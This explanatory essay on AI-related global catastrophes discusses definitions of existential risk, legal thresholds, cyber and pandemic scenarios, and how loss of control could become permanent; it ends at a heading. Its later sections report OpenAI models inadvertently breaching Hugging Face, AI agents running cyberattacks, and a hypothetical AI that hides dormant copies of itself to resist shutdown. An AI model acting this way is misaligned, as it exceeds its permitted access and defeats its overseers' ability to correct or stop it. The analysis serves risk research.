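# Recoverable and Unrecoverable Global Catastrophes in AI Risk

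## What makes a catastrophe recoverable

A global catastrophe is a disaster that seriously damages human well-being across much of the world. Pandemics, world wars and great famines are past examples. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could add new causes. Someone might use an AI system to design a pathogen or attack power grids, or AI systems might themselves act against the people who run them. Some of these disasters would be recoverable, meaning that people would survive with the means and the freedom to rebuild and change course. Others would be unrecoverable. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems would also be unrecoverable. The literature usually calls outcomes this bad existential catastrophes, though "unrecoverable" and "existential" do not match perfectly.

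A disaster's death toll is a poor guide to whether humanity can recover from it. Suppose a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people. Hospitals fail, trade stops for years and several governments fall. No event in recorded history has killed so many people. Yet most of the world's engineers and farmers are still alive, and the survivors can rebuild and change how they run their laboratories.

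Suppose instead that the AI systems running the armies, banks and utilities of the major states stop taking human instructions but kill nobody. Shops stay open, and elections may even continue, though they decide nothing important. If the systems are strong enough that people can never take back control, no later generation can undo the arrangement, even if it judges it a mistake. This disaster would then be unrecoverable despite causing no deaths, while one that kills 800 million people can be recoverable. That conclusion depends on the loss of control being permanent, but loss of control comes in degrees and some of it would be temporary.

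### The definitions

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, acknowledged that the term "global catastrophe" has no sharp definition, but they gave rough bounds on its size. An event with 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake, is too small. One with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses is large enough, even if some region escapes unharmed. They deliberately left the range in between vague. Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, simplified this to a minimum of roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses, which removes the vague range.

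By this measure, global catastrophes have happened before. Bostrom and Cirkovic's examples include the Black Death, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Humanity survived all of them, but that is weaker evidence of resilience than it looks, because if humanity had died out, no one would be left to consider the record.

The size of a disaster does not determine whether it is recoverable. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"). People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with the damage. A terminal disaster either annihilates its targets or permanently cripples them in ways that radically reduce their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. For one person, life in prison is terminal in this sense, as is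 death. An existential risk is both global and terminal, so a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The word "terminal" misleads many readers. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* points out that it suggests human extinction, while the definition also covers events that people would survive. This is why the definition includes the bloodless takeover. Bostrom classified a world war with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, and even a temporary worldwide dark age as endurable.

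Bostrom reworded his 2002 definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), describing an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". The new word "premature" excludes an extinction that comes only when physics makes further survival impossible, after humanity has realized a good part of its potential. "Desirable" adds a value judgement, so people who agree on every fact about a future could still disagree on whether it was an existential catastrophe.

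In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risks as those that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts existential catastrophes by their permanent outcome: extinction ("a world without humans"), unrecoverable collapse ("a world without civilization"), or unrecoverable dystopia, where civilization is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He excludes new dark ages, terrible as they would be, because humanity could recover from them.

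*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023), a survey of possible definitions, treats Bostrom's 2013 wording and Ord's as essentially equivalent. This is true of their one-line definitions, but their lists of cases differ because Bostrom measures the future against "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest anyone could feasibly reach. His four classes are extinction before maturity, "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity, a maturity with a dismal flaw that nobody can fix, and ruin after a good start. Stagnation includes both a collapse from which people never recover and "plateauing", in which progress levels off permanently somewhat above today's level.

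Plateauing can be an existential catastrophe without being unrecoverable in the plain sense. On Bostrom's scheme, a free and comfortable society that stayed at roughly the present level of technology forever would count as an existential catastrophe, even if its members could have chosen otherwise at any time. The catastrophe would become unrecoverable if, as in Bostrom's own example, a stable global regime blocked further change.

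### Three tests

Under these definitions, a catastrophe is recoverable only if enough people survive, they keep or can rebuild the material means of civilization, and they are free to change course. Each of Ord's kinds of existential catastrophe fails a different one of these conditions.

The survival test requires "enough" survivors because a few may not form a lasting population. Bostrom noted that some people might survive the immediate effects of a nuclear war but civilization could then collapse, and that humans living under stone-age conditions may or may not be harder to wipe out than other animals. A count of survivors just after the event can therefore mislead, because recovery depends on whether the population persists and grows again.

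If the test is whether people would have the material means to rebuild, the presumption favours recovery. People built an industrial civilization once without a model to copy, and Bostrom granted in a 2013 paper that one might expect their descendants to do it again even after a complete collapse. Anyone who calls a collapse permanent therefore needs to explain what would prevent rebuilding. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, uses the same boundary in its entry on the subject. It classifies a collapse as existential only if it is both global and irreversible, and as a global catastrophe if it is only global.

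The freedom test is the hardest to apply because people can fail it without knowing. Greaves describes a dictatorship that takes over the world with the help of powerful AI. Life becomes grim and a resistance forms. Its members expect to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes, which is reasonable given the evidence they have. Only the inner circle knows that the technology has made the regime's rule permanent. Greaves calls this case "secret lock-in", where lock-in means that a state of the world has become able to resist change indefinitely. An observer in that world would see plenty of people, working factories and an active opposition, and might well wrongly class the disaster as recoverable.

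The imagined pandemic easily passes the survival test. It also passes the tests of means and freedom, provided that the disorder it leaves behind does not turn into something worse. That condition may not hold, because in many kinds of disaster, as Bostrom and Cirkovic observe, much of the damage comes from secondary effects on social order. The bloodless takeover passes the tests of survival and means but fails the test of freedom.

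### What comes back, and for whom

"Recovery" can mean that the population returns to its former size, that industry returns to its former level, or that people regain the ability to choose a good future. These often happen together, but one can happen without the others.

Population can recover after a catastrophe even if industry does not. Greaves lists several outcomes as comparable to extinction, including a war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller humanity at subsistence level, with advanced technology never re-emerging. The population might grow again over the centuries, but people would still live by hand tools. Industry could also recover under a totalitarian government that nobody could replace. Such a government could rebuild every power station and port that a war had destroyed, and economic output could recover fully without people regaining their freedom.

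Industry may return many times without lasting. Bostrom's 2013 paper uses the term "recurrent collapse" for a scenario in which civilization endlessly falls and recovers. He doubts that such a cycle is likely. Its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down civilization every time, too weak to cause human extinction, and consistent enough to recur despite different starting conditions and whatever each civilization learned from the last. The longer the period, the more likely it is that humanity will either reach technological maturity or collapse permanently. Still, a rebuilt economy does not prove that civilization has recovered if the cause of the earlier collapse remains.

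The ability to choose seems the most important of the three because it lets people repair the other two. Bostrom makes a related argument that humanity may be badly mistaken about what a good future would look like, so keeping the power to find out and change course is very valuable. By this reasoning, a smaller and poorer population that kept this power would be in a better position than a large and rich one that lost it. The argument assumes that people would use the power reasonably well, which is not guaranteed.

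"Recoverable" describes what happens to civilization, not to the people a disaster kills. In the pandemic above, civilization recovers after more than 800 million people die. A recoverable disaster can also destroy whole peoples. When Bostrom introduced the term "endurable", he wrote that it does not mean acceptable or minor, and that an event humanity endures may be terminal for a persecuted group, as it was for several Indian nations in the Americas. The same paper calls even the worst disasters of history "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, which is the only perspective from which that can be true.

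### How long is too long

Suppose a disaster sets humanity back 10,000 years and then, after all that time, people regain everything they had lost. Was it recoverable?

A catastrophe that takes 10,000 years to recover from is recoverable on Bostrom's definition. He writes in his 2013 paper that a delay before humanity makes good use of its resources matters little, and that even a delay of several million years would be "brief" in this sense. He also separates harms that affect numerous generations from those that affect all or almost all future generations, and counts only the latter as existential. At 25 years per generation, 10,000 years is 400 generations, which includes a great many people but only a tiny share of those who could live if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years.

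By a more ordinary standard, a setback lasting thousands of years is not recoverable. Ord dates the beginnings of farming in the Fertile Crescent to around 10,000 years ago and the oldest written records to about 5,000 years ago. A setback of that length would outlast every state and language that now exists. Nobody alive at the time of the disaster, nor any descendant they could picture, would see the recovery. People would probably also forget the error that caused the disaster, so humanity could rebuild its industry and then repeat the mistake.

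Greaves offers a way to make the disagreement exact. She defines an existential catastrophe by how much of the expected value of the future it takes away, where expected value means the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability and added up. In simplified form, an event C qualifies if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

Here V is the value of how things turn out, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. The right-hand side sets the threshold relative to extinction, so C must destroy most of the value that extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She considers this vagueness appropriate because the concept itself is vague.

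The numbers in these examples are invented. If the future holds a billion years of equal value and recovery is certain, a wasted stretch of 10,000 years removes 0.001% of the total, far below the thresholds of α at 50% and 90%. If civilization had only 20,000 years left, the same setback would remove half the total, which is right at the 50% threshold. If the future is long but there is a 60% chance that civilization never recovers, the expected loss is about 60%, which is existential with α at 50% but not at 90%. The length of the setback hardly matters in that last case, because nearly all of the loss comes from the chance that it never ends.

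The same method deals with disasters that are almost permanent. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. In expected value, the takeover is a disaster on the scale of extinction. If a good future is worth 100 and life under the regime is worth 0, the takeover cuts the expected value from 100 to 1. If "potential" instead meant the best future still possible, the takeover would have destroyed none of it, because the 1% chance keeps that future open. If someone did overthrow the regime, Greaves would say that an existential catastrophe had happened and that an equally large piece of good fortune had then reversed it. An existential catastrophe in her sense is therefore not always strictly unrecoverable, and whether it was would be clear only in hindsight.

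The value "if C" depends on how it is calculated. Suppose the people in the secret lock-in case discover that the regime is permanent. Their estimate of the future's value drops sharply, so a calculation that simply updates on the news would class the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this result odd, though not absurd. She prefers counterfactual imaging, a calculation that counts only what an event would cause. The discovery does not cause the lock-in, so the takeover is still the catastrophe, as intuition suggests.

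A drawback of her approach is that, on its own, it doesn't require the harm to last. She gives the deliberately unrealistic example of a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in this century, all of them in torment, after which the world returns to normal by 2200. With enough victims, the loss of expected value matches that of extinction. Yet the catastrophe is recoverable on the three tests, because humanity ends up with its population, industry and freedom intact. Greaves accepts that one might add a condition of permanence to exclude such cases.

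A claim that a catastrophe is "recoverable" is incomplete without a period for the recovery and an estimate of how likely recovery is within it. A 10,000-year setback is, for practical purposes, unrecoverable over a century or two, which is about as far ahead as any government could claim to plan.

### What the law calls catastrophic

Legislators use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller events. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most advanced AI models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. According to the explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law,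 does*, the incidents that count involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crimes that a model commits autonomously, or loss of control.

New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm." *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the threshold as 100 or more deaths or a billion dollars in damages. The governor signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the amended act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. Both laws also require large developers to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, so the threshold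 in the legal definition also applies to what companies must plan for.

| Threshold or event | People | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| "Critical harm" in the earlier RAISE Act | 100 or more killed | $1 billion |
| Too small to be a global catastrophe (Bostrom and Cirkovic) | 10,000 killed | $10 billion |
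| Large enough to be a global catastrophe (Bostrom and Cirkovic) | 10 million killed | $10 trillion |
| The imagined pandemic | More than 800 million killed | Not specified |

The legal threshold is 200,000 times lower in number of victims, and 10,000 times lower in money, than the level that Bostrom and Cirkovic were sure would count as a global catastrophe. It is also well below the earthquake they dismissed as too small. This is reasonable for a law about planning and disclosure, since a company that prepares for an incident with 50 victims may catch the early stages of something far larger. But a company that says it has assessed "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense may not have considered events that civilization could not recover from.

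The definition also has a gap that lowering its numerical thresholds would not close. It lists loss of control as an incident, but counts it only if deaths, injuries or damage follow. Read literally, it would cover a model that escaped its operators and wrecked a billion dollars' worth of equipment, but not a permanent takeover that hurt nobody and damaged nothing.

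## Cyber and biological disasters that civilization could survive

Two computer failures of the past decade each cost at least $10 billion, ten times the threshold in the California and New York laws. Both paralysed large companies around the world, but the companies rebuilt their systems and carried on. Pandemics have a longer history and have killed far more people. Advanced AI could make both kinds of disaster larger or more frequent. Civilization would probably survive most of them, but recovery from the rare, extreme cases of either kind is doubtful.

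### When the same software fails everywhere

In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from the servers of a little-known Ukrainian software firm to some of the largest businesses in the world. It was a "wiper", a program that destroys the data on the machines it reaches. Fortune (2018) reported that Britain and then the United States blamed Russia, which denied it and pointed out that the software had infected Russian computers too. A list of losses on Zinio, a digital newsstand, includes $870 million at the drug company Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion, of which the six companies on the list account for only about $2.3 billion.

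To recover, Maersk, the largest container shipping company in the world, had to reinstall more than 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications, CIO Dive reported, citing Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe. Staff did it in ten days, although he thought a job of that size would normally take at least six months. While it had essentially no working computers, the company coordinated its operations by hand, as SecurityWeek reported, and its volume fell by only 20%.

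The other failure was an accident. On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Within 90 minutes it had crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted hospitals, banks and airports, Semafor reported. The update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024). In *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500*, the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Parametrix's chief executive thought the worldwide cost could reach $15 billion, of which insurers would cover at most $3 billion, according to Neowin. By the time those estimates came out, CrowdStrike said more than 97% of the affected Windows systems were back online.

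The failure of fewer than one machine in a hundred did this much harm because so many important organizations had bought the same product. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of losing their computers for a week. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals go down in a typical year, at different times, and their neighbours take the patients. If instead all 1,000 hospitals depend on one program with a 1% chance per year of failing, nothing happens in most years. But when the program fails, every hospital loses its computers on the same morning, and none can take another's patients. The average number of hospital failures is the same in both cases, but only the shared program can produce a national emergency.

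### Why the damage usually stops

Malicious software usually leaves the hardware intact. If the owner has a clean copy of the data, staff can wipe the computer and restore it, as Maersk did on a huge scale. Meanwhile, other staff can often run the business with phones and paper, at a lower volume. Software makers also publish a patch, an update that closes the hole the attackers used, so the same attack no longer works on machines that install it.

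All of these remedies have weak points. Attackers can destroy backups on the same network as the original data. Manual operation depends on people who still know how the work was done before computers, and there are fewer of them every year. Patches depend on update systems, and the CrowdStrike outage began in one. Parametrix found that industries that rely on physical computers took longer to recover than those using cloud systems, and it warned insurers not to model future failures on this outage alone.

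After the outage, CrowdStrike promised more internal testing and staggered releases, in which an update goes to a few customers before the rest. With a staggered release, the bug would still have crashed a small batch of machines, but the company would have had time to stop the rollout.

### How large a cyberattack could get

The NotPetya cyberattack caused $10 billion in damage, a loss that Bostrom and Cirkovic considered too small for a global catastrophe. They considered $10 trillion large enough. Cyberattacks with losses between those figures have only been modeled. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and Cambridge researchers modeled an attack on a major payment system used by financial firms and estimated how much world output would fall over five years at three levels of severity.

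The mildest version of Lloyd's systemic risk scenario costs $2.2 trillion and the most extreme costs $16 trillion. The headline figure of $3.5 trillion is an average weighted by probability, and the mildest version contributes the most to it because it is by far the most likely. *Lloyd's systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn* (Insurance-Canada.ca) gives the probabilities of the three versions, from mildest to most extreme, as 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12%. Multiplying their total, 3.94%, by $3.5 trillion gives the figure of about $140 billion that Lloyd's calls the expected loss.

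Lloyd's describes the probabilities as chances over the next five years, but it also labels the 3.32% case a one-in-30-year event. An event that happens once in 30 years on average has about a 16% chance of happening in any five-year period. If the labels are right, the expected loss over five years is between four and five times the published figure.

Lloyd's expects a full recovery by the third year. Only the extreme version, which it rates as a one-in-1,000-year event, causes losses above $10 trillion. These results are reassuring, but they come from a model of attacks that Lloyd's acknowledges "have never been seen", according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*. The figures also measure lost output and leave out deaths.

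### Attacks that AI systems run

Until recently, hackers used AI mostly to speed up work that people directed, such as writing deceptive emails. In November 2026, Google's threat analysts described what they believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers' system monitored new patches, worked out which flaw each one fixed, and attacked machines that had not installed the patch. The stolen data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

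A patch protects only the people who install it, and it reveals the flaw to everyone else. When attackers needed weeks to exploit a revealed flaw, a company could update its machines once a month and be reasonably safe. An automated system leaves much less time. Google also counted 22 flaws in August 2026 that attackers had exploited before the software's makers knew of them, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the earlier part of 2026. The August figure covers only one month, and Google's count includes attackers who did not use AI.

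Governments are reporting similar attacks. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Four of the attacks succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those broke in without causing major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Italy's response team saw agents break into many systems within a few hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026.

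The British agency adds that the weaknesses are old ones, such as default passwords and badly configured servers. Organizations at least already know how to fix these. The attacks are now faster, more persistent and cheaper, but many are crude. After one pair of patches in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work. Google's analysts found that the automated tools leave noisy traces, which makes them easier to detect.

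In the longer term, AI could let attackers do widespread damage without relying on software that their victims share. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update did widespread damage because the victims used the same software. An attacker with thousands of agents could hit thousands of different systems in the same hour, each through its own weakness. Variety in software would then give less protection than it does now. Nobody has reported an attack like that on a damaging scale, but the Italian cases suggest that agents can already do part of it.

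AI developers can also cause a breach without meaning to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. This was a temporary, small-scale loss of control.

### AI on the defending side

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Several of the signatories sell AI models or security services, so they profit if people take the warning seriously. The companies also argued that AI gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up over years. They called this period a "defenders' window" (Insurance Journal,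 *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

AI is finding possible software flaws faster than people can fix them. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical in severity, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026). Help Net Security reported that the projects' maintainers have become the bottleneck, and Anthropic describes the gap between finding and fixing flaws as a major challenge. Until someone fixes a flaw, an attacker with a similar model can find it too.

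A more ambitious approach is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Ordinary testing tries a program on many inputs, whereas a formal proof covers every permitted input, and a computer checks the proof. These proofs used to take experts years, so hardly anyone wrote them for everyday software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Claude model, in a project with the start-up Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

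According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 entry points, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a simplified model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs will finish without crashing or misusing memory. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs. For example, a payment program that never crashes could still send money to the wrong account if nobody stated and proved that it wouldn't.

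### Flaws in the mathematics

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, is shared more widely than any program. It also protects the repair process. Before a computer accepts an update, it checks a digital signature showing that the update comes from the real manufacturer. If attackers could forge that signature, they could spread malicious code through the same updates that normally stop attacks.

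Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so organizations have to replace the method rather than patch individual programs. The companies said that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the "post-quantum" standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Their own move to those standards had been several years away, and they now plan to make it in the first half of 2027.

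It is unclear how serious the weaknesses are because the companies are withholding their methods. The statement confirmed that weaknesses exist but did not describe a working attack. Two days earlier, Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still urged businesses to switch quickly. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, researchers expect attacks to improve. Otto concludes that agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another quickly, matters more than faith in any single algorithm.

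The newer methods may have weaknesses too. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used AI to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted that month by Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, because engineers are already replacing the old methods and can still change their choices. He made an exception for a future in which AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that cryptographers rely on, which would leave engineers with nothing to switch to.

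### A long worldwide blackout

Maersk recovered from NotPetya partly because most of the world was unaffected. It could buy new computers, its staff could travel to work, and the power stayed on. An attack that cut off electricity across most of the world for months would remove that outside support. Water pumps, fuel stations, hospitals and phone networks depend on electricity, and so do the factories that make replacement parts for the grid. Deaths would come mainly from thirst, disease and hunger, and the total would depend on how quickly engineers restored power.

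Experts disagree about whether a cyberattack could cause a long worldwide blackout. The main argument against it is that the world has no single grid. Thousands of companies run separate networks with different equipment, much of which operators can work by hand. When hackers cut power to part of Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and closing the switches themselves. However, different equipment gives less protection against AI agents that can work on many systems in parallel, and an attack that physically damaged large transformers would leave engineers waiting a year or more for replacements.

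A blackout that lasted several months would probably be a global catastrophe by any definition, but people would still know how to generate electricity. A permanent collapse would need a further cause, such as a war that began in the confusion.

### What determines the toll of a pandemic

Deaths in a pandemic are permanent, unlike the damage to a wiped computer, which engineers can reinstall. The harm from a pandemic depends mainly on how many people catch the disease before countermeasures arrive and how many of them it kills.

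Epidemiologists describe how easily a disease spreads by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each patient infects when nobody is immune. In the simplest textbook model, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and nobody changes their behaviour, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease is the number z that satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

The table applies this to a world of 8 billion people. The values of R and the death rates are invented for illustration.

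| R | Share infected | People never infected | Deaths if 1% of patients die | Deaths if 30% of patients die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 3.3 billion | 47 million | 1.4 billion |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 billion | 64 million | 1.9 billion |
| 3 | 94% | 480 million | 75 million | 2.3 billion |
| 5 | 99.3% | 56 million | 79 million | 2.4 billion |

Every case in the table is a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's measure, but leaves billions of people alive. Once R is above 2, making the disease more contagious adds few deaths, because most people catch it anyway, but it does make the outbreak harder to control. To make an outbreak shrink, people have to prevent a fraction 1 − 1/R of infections, which is half of them when R is 2 and 80% when R is 5. In a real outbreak, frightened people stay at home, so the share infected is usually lower than the model predicts.

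When symptoms appear can matter as much as either number. Health workers stopped the SARS outbreak of 2003 at fewer than 1,000 deaths, largely because patients were most infectious after they became visibly ill, so doctors could find and isolate them in time. Isolating sick people is not enough to stop a disease that spreads before they feel sick.

Delay also leaves less time to respond. If an outbreak starts with 100 people and doubles every week, about 100,000 people will have caught it after ten weeks and about 105 million after 20. If a test or vaccine arrives at week ten, the outbreak is about a thousand times smaller than it would be at week 20.

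Lloyd's also modelled a pandemic in *Lloyd's human pandemic scenario reveals potential global economic loss of $13.6trn* (2024), with losses over five years ranging from $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion, or 1.1% to 6.4% of world output. The extreme cyberattack would cost about 2.5% on the same measure, so even the worst of these scenarios would be a deep slump rather than a collapse.

| Event | Loss | Recovery |
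|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | Maersk reinstalled its systems in 10 days |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Up to $15 billion | More than 97% of affected Windows systems soon back online |
| Attack on a payment system (Lloyd's model) | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion over five years | Full recovery by year three |
| Human pandemic (Lloyd's model) | $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion over five years | Not specified |

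### What AI adds to biological risk

AI can speed up vaccine design and help health agencies notice unusual outbreaks. The same general knowledge could help someone who wanted to cause an outbreak. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with a textbook and a search engine.

Uplift could let many people with little training attempt attacks that only specialists can carry out today, which would raise the number of attempts. It could also help a few specialists do something that nobody can do today, which would raise the worst possible toll. A safeguard that stops an untrained person, such as a model that refuses dangerous questions, may do little against an expert who can break a project into innocent-looking pieces.

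The main disagreement is over whether attackers are now held back by a lack of knowledge or a lack of practical skill. AI would remove the knowledge obstacle, since a model can answer questions at any hour and help when an experiment fails. It would help much less with practical skill, because laboratory work depends on materials, equipment and hands-on techniques that take years to learn. A model's score on a written biology exam measures only knowledge, so it cannot settle the disagreement. A better test is to give one group of people an AI system and a similar group only the internet, then compare what each achieves on harmless tasks in a real laboratory.

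Every step of a cyberattack takes place on a computer, which is why an AI system could run the one Google described without a human. A biological attack still needs a person or machine to handle physical material. That gives defenders more chances to intervene, for example by having suppliers screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences. This advantage may shrink as laboratories automate more of their work.

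### A slow and silent pandemic

A very lethal disease often limits its own spread, because its victims fall ill quickly and other people avoid them. A disease can escape this limit if it spreads for a long time before it does visible harm, as HIV does. Without treatment, people usually develop AIDS about ten years after infection, and they can infect others throughout that time. HIV had reached several continents before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981, and it has since killed more than 40 million people. It did not threaten civilization, partly because it spreads only through certain kinds of contact.

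The feared case is a disease that spreads as easily as influenza but, like HIV, takes years to cause serious illness. By the time anyone noticed it, most of the world might already be infected, and closing borders would achieve nothing. The response would depend on finding a treatment before large numbers of people began to die.

Experts disagree about whether such a disease is possible. Natural selection doesn't favor combining these properties, and an engineered pathogen would mutate as it spread, perhaps becoming milder. But the lack of selection for this combination doesn't show that it is impossible, and natural diseases are weak evidence of what a deliberate designer could make.

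There is also disagreement about whether a pandemic could end civilization. In a simple model, even a disease that killed everyone it infected would leave 1.6 billion people uninfected if R, the average number of people each case infects at the start of the outbreak, were 2, and 56 million if R were 5. Remote islands, ships and isolated communities would add to the survivors. Tens of millions of people are far more than a population needs to sustain itself. But they might be unable to keep farms and power stations running after losing nearly everyone who had done that work, so the doubt is more about the means of recovery than about survival.

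### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium is a hypothetical synthetic organism with all of these molecules reversed. Building one would require major advances in synthetic biology. AI could bring it closer by speeding up biological research in general.

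Biologists have warned against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, because they fear that living things would have little defence against them. Immune systems recognize invaders partly by the shape of their molecules and may not recognize reversed ones. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. If mirror bacteria could grow outside the laboratory, they might spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants.

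A human pandemic slows down when it runs out of people to infect, but a bacterium living in soil would not need human hosts to keep spreading. It would eventually reach survivors who hid on an island. New drugs might protect people, since chemists can make mirror-image antibiotics, but nobody could treat every forest and wheat field. If enough crops and wild plants died, the survivors would lose the means to rebuild.

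Experts dispute several steps in this scenario. A mirror bacterium would struggle to use much of the food around it, because most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for it. It could live on the few that are identical to their mirror images, but it would perhaps grow too slowly to compete with ordinary bacteria. Immune systems might also recognize more of it than the pessimists expect. Making a mirror bacterium to test these questions could itself cause the disaster.

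People also disagree about which research to stop. Chemists already make mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. These molecules cannot reproduce and do not pose a danger comparable to that of a mirror bacterium. A ban only on creating whole mirror organisms would allow this work, but it would also let people develop many of the parts a mirror bacterium would need. A ban that also covered work on those parts would be safer but would block more potential medicines.

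## How extinction or loss of control could become permanent

A capable AI system, or a government using one, could watch what the survivors of a catastrophe did and work against it. A mirror bacterium might evolve resistance to a drug, but it could not find out which laboratory was working on the next drug and sabotage it. Blackouts and earthquakes involve no planning either. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on how humanity might die out, some cataclysms of the distant past might have killed everyone if they had happened today. Yet even after an event on that scale, a shelter or a crop that kept people alive one year would probably do so again the next.

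*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses this difference to classify incidents in which AI systems escape human direction. In an accidental incident, such as a group of automated systems competing for electricity until supplies run out, the harm stops once people disconnect the systems from each other. In an adversarial incident, the AI system adapts to whatever people do to stop it. For example, it might hide dormant copies of itself on ordinary devices and restart them when people relax emergency measures.

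An opponent that learns from people's failed attempts to recover can make recovery much less likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. If people make one attempt each year, and every attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works within 50 years is 99.5%. But if an opponent learns from each failure and halves the chance of the next attempt, the second attempt has a 5% chance, the third 2.5%, and so on. Even if people keep trying forever, the chance that they ever succeed is then only about 19%, and most of that comes from the first two attempts. People also learn from failure, and if they learn faster than the opponent, their chances improve with time and they will probably recover.

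### Whether AI could kill everyone

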